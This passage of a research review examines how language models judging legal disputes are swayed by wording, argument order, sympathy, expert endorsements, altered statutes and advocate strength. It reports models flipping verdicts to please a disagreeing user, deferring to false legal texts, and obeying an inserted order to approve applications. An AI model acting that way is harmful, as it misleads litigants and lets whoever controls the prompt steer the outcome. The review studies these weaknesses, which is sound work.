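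Arbel and Hoffman argue that people are no better. Choi also asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer, and the models' answers were 20 to 24 points away. But this compares disagreement among different people with a model's distance from the human average. It doesn't show how often one person changes an answer when the question is reworded.

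Their own experiment more strongly supports the view that wording matters little when a text points clearly one way. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

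### What newer models do

Purushothama and colleagues tested no reasoning models. They describe a follow-up in which Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) gave GPT-5 questions based on the same material, in fewer formats. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers changed relatively little when the prompt changed, but they still differed from people's.

Reasoning does not always help. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. Logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced the answers, and the models correctly labeled fewer than 70% of about 196,000 items. Some mid-sized models without reasoning did better than openly available reasoning models. The models were judging arguments rather than answering one question in several formats, so this result does not directly conflict with the one from varying the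 format.

*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested three leading models on expert legal questions rewritten in ordinary language, with only the description of the situation changed. The rewriting barely affected one model but significantly changed the performance of others. A model's score on lawyers' phrasing may therefore not predict how well it serves a tenant without a lawyer who describes the same problem in everyday words.

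The most recent evidence comes from *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, the customer-support test described earlier. It also compared positive and negative versions of each rule, such as "the agent gives the refund deadline" and "the agent does not omit the refund deadline". Across six models, switching between the two versions changed 12.1% of verdicts with English rules and 14.1% with Korean ones. Turning a condition into an exception had a similar effect. On one set of items with Korean rules, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent when nothing was reworded, so some of its 24.3% is probably noise.

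### Does it help to argue first?

The reordered version of the oven dispute puts Denton's argument before the bakery's. Everything else has to stay the same, including the order in which the final question names the two companies. The tester runs both versions many times. If the bakery wins 70% of runs when its argument comes first and 50% when it comes second, going first raises its win rate by 20 percentage points.

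Each argument must also make sense on its own. If Denton's argument begins "The bakery is wrong about that", moving it to the top means the model reads it before the claim Denton is answering. The model's answer could then change because the text no longer makes sense, rather than because of the order itself.

Much of the evidence on position concerns model graders, language models that score other models' outputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models pick the better of two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On 21 tasks (72%), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred whichever answer came first, a result that chance would rarely produce. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 tasks (59%), which is consistent with no overall preference for either position.

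The answers in each pair were about equally good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little difference in quality to outweigh the effect of position. A lawsuit with strong arguments on both sides might be similar, but a court must also apply a rule to facts, and a clear rule such as the ten-day clause could easily outweigh a preference for the first argument. Position effects in graders are a reason to test legal disputes in both orders, but we cannot infer from them how large the effect will be in those disputes.

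The order of the rules may matter as well. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), language models applied a written policy to records of what AI agents had done. In one record, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request. One model called the record unsafe under the original policy and in all three repeats. It called the record safe when the policy's exception came first, even though the exception was irrelevant to the case. Statutes and contracts contain many exceptions, so a similar test on legal texts would be easy to build.

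A model's preference for an answer in a particular position can depend on the prompt. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that a model chose option A only 26.6% of the time after receiving an instruction meant to remove bias. Its choices had been more balanced before. The project also found that some models changed their classification of an ambiguous item nearly every time the template or the order of the categories changed.

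### Why wording affects the answer

A model learns from its training text which words tend to follow others. Some question forms are more often followed by "yes", whatever the subject. Earlier research cited by Purushothama and colleagues found that asking a model whether it agrees can make it more likely to agree. A model can also favor a particular label, such as "A", or whichever option comes first.

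Such a preference can change the conclusion in a close case but not in a clear one. Suppose the facts alone would give "covered" a probability of 55%, and a preference for "yes" adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer "yes" stands for. The model would then put "covered" at 65% when asked whether Steve is covered, but at 45% when asked whether he is not covered, so its conclusion would flip. If the facts alone had given "covered" 90%, both questions would have led to the same conclusion. This is one likely reason some of Choi's disputes were far more sensitive than others.

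Negation causes a separate problem, because a model may respond as if the word "not" were missing. In some negated formats, the more people thought a loss was covered, the less likely the model was to conclude that it was. Purushothama and colleagues could not predict which models, formats and disputes would show this reversal.

Order matters partly because of how most language models process text. The model represents each word using only the words before it, so its representation of Denton's argument reflects the bakery's argument only if the bakery's comes first. The final answer draws on both arguments in either order, but the internal numbers that represent them differ. Writing out an analysis may reduce these effects by letting the model restate the issue before it chooses. It may also preserve an early lean toward one side, as in the "unreasonably late" example.

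Some apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that automatic scoring often fails when a reply departs from the expected format. If a program looks for "A" and the model writes "Steve is covered", the program may record an error even though the conclusion is the same. Scoring errors probably explain little of the insurance results, because Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies from one Llama model and found that their method had misread only ten.

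### When a reworded question is a different question

Some flips may be correct because the rewording has shifted the burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the right answer is no both to "Has the bakery shown that the delay was unreasonable?" and to "Has Denton shown that it was reasonable?" The bakery therefore loses under the first wording and Denton loses under the second. A tester who assumed that both wordings should produce the same winner would wrongly count these answers as a contradiction.

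Part of this objection applies to the insurance study. Someone who is undecided about Steve's GPS device can decline both to agree and to disagree that he is covered. People in the earlier survey could choose "can't decide", while the scoring of the models compared only two answers. But indecision can't justify answering "yes" both when asked to agree that he is covered and when asked to agree that he is not, or changing the conclusion when two listed options swap places.

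The simplest way to check that two wordings are equivalent is to limit what changes. Purushothama and colleagues kept each dispute the same and varied only the question, using nine fixed templates that a reader can inspect quickly. Choi's 10,000 machine-written paraphrases are harder to check, and some change the wording more. But real users rephrase the whole problem, so fixed templates miss much of the variation that occurs in practice.

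*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* separates edits certified as equivalent from those that are only nearly so, and clear cases from ambiguous ones. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of verdict flips involved an ambiguous case or a nearly equivalent edit, which could explain them. Another 18% to 43% occurred in clear cases after a certified edit. One of the certified edits, moving the exception to the front, is debatable because it may change which duty seems most important. Excluding it lowers the range to 15% to 34%. Ambiguity therefore can't explain every change, though these percentages are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts.

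Another check is to give each wording to a separate group of people. This is especially informative for questions of ordinary meaning, because the legal test is how ordinary readers understand the text. If people's answers shift as much as the model's, the two wordings probably don't mean the same thing. For a question about who must prove what, the readers would need to be lawyers, since other people could easily miss the difference.

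## Do sympathy and emotional detail change the verdict?

Sympathetic details rarely change a model's verdict when a stated rule decides the case. In a war crimes appeal, such details swayed federal judges but not GPT-4o, and hardship stories barely changed how often eight other models approved applications. Models do respond to a person's suffering or an employer's prestige when they rate someone's character or set damages, tasks that have no fixed answer. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. There is little evidence that any of the models studied can weigh a rule against mercy where the law calls for both.

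### A war crimes appeal

Experiments show that sympathy sometimes influences judges' decisions, even though they are supposed to put it aside. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) found that judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt when the debtor had spent the money on caring for a sick relative than when the debtor had spent it on a spring-break trip.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave each of 31 US federal judges one of four versions of an appeal modeled on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a weak precedent either supported the conviction or pointed toward acquittal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed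 by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students did the reverse of the judges, following the precedent and showing no significant response to the defendant's character. In the experiment described earlier, Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which decided as the students did.

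| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Sympathy could still have had a modest effect on GPT-4o's decisions. The model upheld the conviction almost every time the precedent supported doing so, so an effect could only have shown up in the other half of the runs, 25 for each defendant. If the model was roughly evenly split in those runs, a difference between the two defendants would have had to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. An effect as large as the judges' would probably have shown up, but one of 10 or 15 points could easily have been missed.

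Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a post that Claude drafted and they edited, calls this behavior formalist, meaning that the model applies legal rules strictly whatever the human circumstances. The post suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, and a later study that included GPT-4o found an instruction that removed the formalism entirely.

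Training is a more plausible cause. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which may not show what actually influenced the judge. In the war crimes experiment, for example, the judges discussed the precedent and policy in their written reasons but never mentioned the defendant's character, although character predicted their decisions and the precedent did not. A model trained on millions of pages of such reasons would learn that sympathy is not a ground for deciding a case.

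### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident described earlier, in which a court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had already given this case to 61 federal judges. Some had to apply Wyoming's rule and others South Dakota's standard, and the materials made either the injured plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

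GPT-5 reached the result scored as legally correct in 100% of its runs, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some other models made errors. Neither the sympathetic details nor the switch from a rule to a standard therefore changed any verdict by GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

The judges' 52% score, about what coin tosses would produce, probably understates their competence. In a blog summary published by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report that judges under the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. The scoring counts that as an error, even though the standard may permit it. GPT-5's lead is more convincing under the Wyoming rule, which leaves no such choice. Even there, the judges were less predictable than Klerman and Spamann had expected.

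In this experiment, Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that judges favor the more sympathetic party, only some preference for plaintiffs. The claim that people give in to sympathy where models do not therefore depends heavily on the 31 judges in the war crimes appeal. Those judges' indifference to precedent has more support, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries who decided a similar appeal.

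### Hardship stories and fixed thresholds

The largest test of emotional detail used simpler decisions. For *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency care, each with written rules that determined the answer. They gave the cases to eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several smaller open models.

In one case, a homeowner applied to refinance a mortgage. The rules required a credit score of at least 680, and the homeowner's was 672, so the correct decision was to refuse. One version added a vivid account of unstable housing and personal danger. A second added a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden, to check whether prompt length alone affected the answer. A third raised the score to 700, which should have changed the decision to approval.

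Across all nine cases, the emotional versions lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral ones, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. The two versions received different answers in 2.9% of matched pairs. Slightly more of these changes went against the applicant than in the applicant's favor, which suggests random variation rather than sympathy. The approval rate of one small model, Mistral 7B, was 2.6 points lower after an emotional story, but its share of unusable answers also differed between the versions, which may explain the drop.

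Chun and Elkins had told the models that personal stories were inadmissible, so the result could just show that the models follow instructions. The effect remained negligible when the researchers removed that instruction. When they also placed the story among the facts of the case, approvals rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In its working notes, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 explicitly rejected the story as a reason to decide in every emotional case. But when the researchers inserted a direct order to approve the application regardless, seven of the eight models obeyed it.

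Chun and Elkins describe the emotional effect as about a hundred times smaller in models than in people, but no people decided these nine cases. The human figures come from other research, and the closest match is a review of 48 studies in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence. Such evidence often bears on whether the defendant did it, while a story about unstable housing is irrelevant to whether 672 is more than 680. People given the mortgage case might well have refused the loan nearly every time too.

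The models did worse when the rules required judgment, but emotion was not the reason. Two of the grade appeals depended on whether a student had adequate documentation. When the researchers changed the evidence in these appeals enough to warrant a different decision, the models changed their decisions only about half the time, compared with 97% to 100% in financial and medical cases. Emotional stories did not significantly shift the decisions in any of the nine cases, including these two appeals.

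Only immigration cases produced an effect that was clearly more than chance. In five additional cases, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, well below the 3-point threshold Chun and Elkins had set for practical importance. Before choosing these cases, they excluded immigration rules with broad waivers or rebuttable presumptions, because a personal story might legitimately matter under them. Their results therefore can't show what a model does when an officer can make an exception for hardship.

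### Instructing a model to follow the law or do justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which the rule conflicts with a just outcome. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

People tended to balance law and justice, but the models followed whichever one the instructions named. They largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking them to consider their sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had found no benefit from similar prompts in their single appeal. Both studies tested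 GPT-4o, so its formalism must depend at least partly on what the user asks it to decide.

The two studies' findings on precedent also seem to conflict. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal but had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments. This may be because the precedent in the appeal helped settle an open legal question. If a rule or an instruction has already led a model firmly to one side, adding another authority has little effect.

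Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Some of that consistency may come from considering only the rule and ignoring hardship. People who weigh both have to decide how much each should count, and different people will decide differently.

### Victims, employers and experts

Emotional and social details had more effect in a study that mostly asked models for numbers. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) adapted short scenarios from psychology, changing names and figures to make them harder for models to recognize. Liu tested ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, averaged up to ten valid answers for each version of a scenario, and compared the results with human figures from earlier research.

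| Change to the scenario | What was measured | Effect in models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's tablet | Student's moral character, out of 9 | +0.5 to +1.9 | +0.5 |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Prison sentence | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer | 8 months longer |
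| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | +0.1 to +0.6 | +1.5 |

Every model rated the victim's character higher when their tablet had been broken, although the damage is not evidence of the owner's honesty. The expert's university influenced the models less than it influenced people. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in several scenarios, so some of the ranges cover only four models.

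Much of Gemini's apparent match with people comes from a single extreme answer. Gemini gave only ten awards against each employer, a small sample given that they ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The average was $74.5 million against the prestigious employer and $24.3 million against the ordinary one, a ratio of 3.1. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious employer, because it exceeds the total of ten awards averaging $24.3 million. Without it, the other nine would average about $47 million, and the ratio would fall to 1.9.

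Liu also reports that, unlike people in earlier research, no model rated the victim of a sexual assault lower for having first consented to intimacy. But only the two ChatGPT versions produced ratings both with and without the initial consent. They gave the victim the maximum rating of 9 each time, so a small penalty might not have shown up.

Two of the changes may be legally relevant. Lost pay could be higher at a prestigious employer, and American courts can often consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. A doctor who steals from patients also abuses a position of trust, which can justify a longer sentence. The higher rating for the student with the broken tablet is clearer evidence of an irrelevant influence, but that rating is a judgment of character rather than a verdict.

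### Does it depend on how much room the law leaves?

One explanation for these results is that models ignore emotion when a clear rule decides the case and respond to it when the law leaves room for judgment. This would fit the earlier finding that wording matters most in close disputes. A small bias toward the applicant can't change the fact that 672 is below 680, but it might change a decision about what is reasonable.

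The contrast between Chun and Elkins's results and Liu's seems to support this, but the two studies also asked for different kinds of answers. Small shifts are harder to see in yes-or-no verdicts than in numbers. If a hardship story raised the probability of approval from 1% to 3%, nearly every application would still fail. An equally small shift could add thousands of dollars to an award of damages, and a researcher would see it in the average.

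Other results count against the explanation. South Dakota's standard gave GPT-5 room to choose, but the model's verdicts still didn't vary with sympathy. GPT-4o seems to have been divided in the war crimes appeal when the precedent favored acquittal, but no large sympathy effect appeared there either. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes experiments on contracts in which one side faced genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, as the law allows. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally correct.

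A model may also have a settled preference on a question that the law leaves open. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Sympathetic details are unlikely to change the answer of a model that recommends the same course in every run.

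Models therefore seem to disregard emotion when a rule is clear, but they don't always respond to it when the question is open. The task appears to matter more. Sympathy doesn't change their answers when they are asked for a legal decision, but it does when they are asked to be just or to rate a person's character. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the task, a researcher could give models the same hardship story under three versions of a law, which forbid, permit or require the court to consider hardship, and ask for the same kind of answer each time.

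### When the law allows mercy

Disregarding sympathetic facts is a mistake when the law makes hardship relevant. Suppose Denton's owner is caring for a sick child and would go bankrupt if the company had to return the bakery's $20,000 deposit at once. The bakery still wins under the ten-day clause. But if the governing law let courts spread repayment over time in cases of hardship, the owner's circumstances would be material. A model that ignored them would lack legal sensitivity, although ignoring them counts as invariance when the law makes hardship irrelevant.

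Posner and Saran suggest more broadly that judges' departures from rules may be a strength, since they let a judge avoid an outcome that is legally correct but morally bad. As evidence that GPT-4o judged less well, they point out that it decided like students, who are presumably worse judges than experienced professionals. But professionals can be better judges overall without being better in every way they differ from students. In the war crimes appeal, the judges responded to traits chosen for the experiment because they were legally irrelevant. They also left those traits out of their written reasons, so a defendant would have had nothing to challenge. In the car accident case, the judges' departures from the expected answer didn't favor the more sympathetic party, so they don't look like mercy either.

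In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a response to the war crimes experiment, a sitting bankruptcy judge describes a narrower role for mercy. Cynthia Norton says that bankruptcy judges have "some limited ability" to do equity, which means softening a strict rule for the sake of fairness. Where the law compels a bad result, she would hold her nose "and do it", perhaps adding a footnote that urges the higher court to reconsider. To work this way, a judge must recognize that a rule applies and that it may be unjust, and know whether the law provides a way out.

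Katz and Zamir's results suggest that models have trouble applying a hardship exception. It requires attention to both the rule and the hardship, but an instruction to follow the law leaves out the hardship and an instruction to do justice leaves out the rule. Consistency can make the problem worse. If a third of human judges would grant relief in a deserving case, some applicants would get it, depending on which judge they drew. A model that never grants relief would wrongly deny it to all of them.

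## Do expert claims, false citations and stronger advocacy change the verdict?

All three often change the verdict. In tests from 2026, an expert's irrelevant opinion changed up to 37% of a model's verdicts. When given altered versions of EU laws, six of seven models were less accurate than guessing. In simulated appeals, the stronger of two advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model decided. These effects are much larger than those of hardship stories. They aren't all faults, because a court should respond to a good legal argument and apply a statute that is in force. GPT-5.4 is the newest model with published figures here, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

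### An expert's opinion without reasons

*AFL-Law*, a set of tests from 2026, uses 100 cases from India's Supreme Court. A model first decides each case as a neutral judge. The researchers then add a legally irrelevant expert view that favors one side and count how often the verdict changes. In the oven dispute, the addition might be "A leading contracts scholar believes that Denton should win". Adding such views changed 37% of the verdicts from xAI's Grok 4-3 and 33% from Meta's Llama 4.

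These rates don't subtract the repeat baseline, so the expert's own effect is probably smaller. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) avoids this problem by separating ordinary drift between answers, the effect of any disagreement, and the extra effect of attributing it to an expert.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, eliminated random variation by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly. They gave 11 small and mid-sized open models multiple-choice questions, including some from law exams, and added one line saying that an undergraduate law student, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel thought the answer was, for example, B. The line never included a reason.

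Google's Gemma 3 12B got 46% of the law questions right without a hint. When an undergraduate endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 31%, and when a senior counsel did, it fell to 6%. A correct hint from the senior counsel raised it to 98%. The effect did not grow with every step in seniority, since a wrong hint from the law clerk lowered accuracy slightly less than one from the third-year student.

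Following a senior lawyer's hint can be sensible on an exam question, because senior lawyers are usually right. The test gave correct and incorrect hints equally often, which makes following them look worse than it would be in practice. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are just as easily influenced, but they recorded those models' answers before the models could write any reasoning.

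However, written reasoning doesn't always help. In an example from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), a landowner had a court-ordered right to cross a neighbor's land because there was no other way to the road. A second route later opened, and the neighbor sued to end the crossings. The correct answer was that the right would end, but a note beside the other option claimed that a study supported it. In its written reasoning, the model said the study matched its own analysis before it had done any, then chose the wrong option.

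Other tests found much smaller effects. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short cases to decide in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. Changing a person's credentials or prestige altered 5.8% of decisions on average, and a smaller share in criminal justice. The expert cues in *AFL-Law* favor a particular side, whereas a more impressive credential doesn't indicate what the decision should be.

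### The same facts, told for one side

Framing means describing the same material facts and law in language that favors one side. A neutral account of the oven dispute might read: "The oven arrived fourteen days late. The bakery, which had postponed its opening until April, canceled that afternoon." A version framed for Denton might read: "Although it had no use for an oven before April, the bakery seized on a two-week delay to abandon the deal within hours." The dates and the cancellation clause are the same in both, so the bakery should still win.

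Framing of this general kind changed 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts in *AFL-Law*, 76% when the model reasoned at greater length, and 100% of Grok 4-20-R's. The increase from 71% to 76% is five cases out of 100, which is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes framing more effective. Even if the two settings differed only in those five cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

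The 100% figure is hard to explain unless the framing favored the losing side in every case, or each case had one version for each side. A framing that favors the side already winning gives a model no reason to change its verdict. Either way, the figure would measure how often a writer who wanted to overturn a verdict could do so. Ordinary differences in tone between two honest accounts would presumably have less effect. When Basu and Chakraborty restated facts in positive or negative terms, only 5.0% of decisions changed.

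*FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on questions from law, medicine and finance, and had them answer without reasoning first. It found that models could be moderately accurate but have almost no consistency across framings, so an average score can hide this weakness.

*AFL-Law* also translated the cases into Hindi, Chinese and Spanish and compared the verdicts with those for the English originals. Translation changed fewer verdicts than framing did. More reasoning made the Chinese and Spanish verdicts match the English ones more often, but it did not do so for Hindi, the language most relevant to Indian litigants. Some of the mismatches may come from translation errors, since a mistranslated legal term can change the question.

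### Altered laws

Lawyers often give a model the text of a statute along with the question. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that text is wrong. They wrote 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions from pairs of EU legal acts in which one act, for example, repeals, corrects or extends the other. Seven models answered from memory, then with the genuine texts, and then with altered ones. The instructions warned the models that details might be incomplete or misleading.

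The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column comes from a parallel test with medical exam questions and altered medical passages.

| Model | EU law, from memory | EU law, genuine texts | EU law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
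| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the altered texts were steering most models towards wrong answers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, must have answered at least 49% of the questions correctly from memory but wrongly with the altered texts. Altering only a few passages caused most of the drop in scores. With a fifth of the passages changed, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36% on EU law, compared with 88% with the genuine texts.

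One question was which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the old rules for saithe, while herring remained under a separate regulation. The altered version added the word "uniform" to the new regulation's title and a clause applying it to all fishing voyages completed after its publication. It also moved the herring provisions to a less prominent place. A model that relied on this text would answer that the new regulation covered both fish.

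A lawyer who had only the altered text might well conclude the same, since few people remember herring rules from 1983. The models had no way to look up the official version. The test therefore shows that models rarely reject a false legal text based on what they remember, not that they misread it. Relying on supplied texts also raised their accuracy by 21 to 36 percentage points when the texts were genuine.

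Molfetta and colleagues changed the content of the law. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* isolates the effect of a citation by pairing true and false claims with true and false citations in 220,564 prompts on law and three other subjects.

### Are larger models and legal questions more vulnerable?

Molfetta and colleagues' results give only weak support to their conclusion that larger models are easier to mislead. They base it on GPT-OSS 120B scoring lower with altered texts than the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, but these models come from different companies and differ in more than size. Within the Qwen family, the larger model did slightly better with altered texts, and the two GPT-OSS models were only 0.3 points apart, or three or four questions. The larger models' scores did drop more between genuine and altered texts, but mainly because their scores on genuine texts were higher.

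The paper's claim that law is more vulnerable than medicine also depends on the model. When the texts were altered, four of the seven models scored lower on medicine than on law, but the two GPT-OSS models scored above 50% in medicine and below 14% in law. The two tests also differ because the EU texts are the law that decides the question, while the medical passages are background material written by another model. Genuine passages raised medical scores by no more than three points, so the models had less reason to rely on them.

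A separate part of the study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B on older legal and medical exam questions in varied formats. Four of the changes, such as removing the letters from the options or always putting the correct one last, moved the average legal score by at most 6.3 points, but two others had much larger effects.

| Version of the question | Gemini, law | GPT-OSS 120B, law | Gemini, medicine | GPT-OSS 120B, medicine |
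|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| "None of the provided options is correct" replaces the right answer | 51.8% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Options only, without the question | 65.4% | 59.8% | 52.2% | 48.3% |

Both models picked the right legal answer about 60% of the time or more without seeing the question. Molfetta and colleagues infer that the models exploit patterns in the answer options instead of applying legal knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen these widely used questions during training. Either way, a high score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a new dispute.

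### Trials between stronger and weaker advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) simulated legal advocacy using 15 appeals that had divided real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case.

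In each trial, the deciding model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. The researchers randomly assigned the advocates to sides, so if the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half its trials, however strong or weak the cases were. The experiment included about 24,000 trials across 20 set-ups of deciding models, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

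The table gives results for six of the set-ups. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model decided a case without any arguments, then decided it afresh after reading GPT-5.1's argument for the other side.

| Deciding model | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 7% |
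| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 82% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the one-sided test, because Google had withdrawn the older version.

The average win rates slightly overstate the effect of stronger advocacy, because they count whichever advocate in each pair won more often as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pair, luck alone would give that advocate about 54% of the wins, only four points below the study's lowest average of 58%. But luck does not explain the win rates in the most lopsided pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o.

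A low win rate isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-5 nano seemed the least persuadable model when given both sides' arguments, but a one-sided argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis suggest that it resisted the stronger advocate only because it could not tell which argument was stronger. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were hard to persuade in both tests, which suggests that they had formed a view of the case.

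Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time when the one-sided argument came as a reply to its own earlier verdict, compared with 11% when the prompt did not include that verdict. The argument was no better when it came as a reply, so the model was probably yielding to a user who seemed to disagree.

These trials also offer evidence that the studies of model graders could not, on how the order of arguments affects verdicts in lawsuits. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of these trials, depending on the deciding model. Five set-ups, including both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, significantly favored whichever party came second.

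Some of these changes would have occurred without any reordering. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided the cases without arguments, two runs would have differed at most 6% of the time, so its 18% rate after the reversal suggests a real effect of order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, two runs would have differed between 8% and 20% of the time, so ordinary variation could explain its 11% rate. Both comparisons are rough, since a model may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to consider.

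### Were the winning arguments better or just better written?

A stronger advocate may win by raising a point the other missed or by presenting the same point more attractively. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself. One copy was given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other was not. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of these results was statistically significant on its own, but together they suggest that legal content had some influence on the verdicts.

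As an advocate, GPT-5.1 also rested its main argument on the wording of the law more often than GPT-4o did (35% of the time, compared with 14%). GPT-4o usually appealed to the law's purpose. Arguments based mainly on wording won more often, but that may reflect the cases, because an advocate has to argue from purpose when the wording is against its side.

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. The models also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The models may therefore have been responding partly to qualities that the graduates did not value.

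News coverage was less cautious than the study. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* quotes Suttle as saying that a very persuadable decision-maker gives an advantage to people who can afford the best advocates. The same would be true of a human judge, and the experiment included no human judges. The paper describes the question of how much persuasion is excessive as political. The cases it used had divided appeal judges, so advocacy would probably matter less in a routine dispute.

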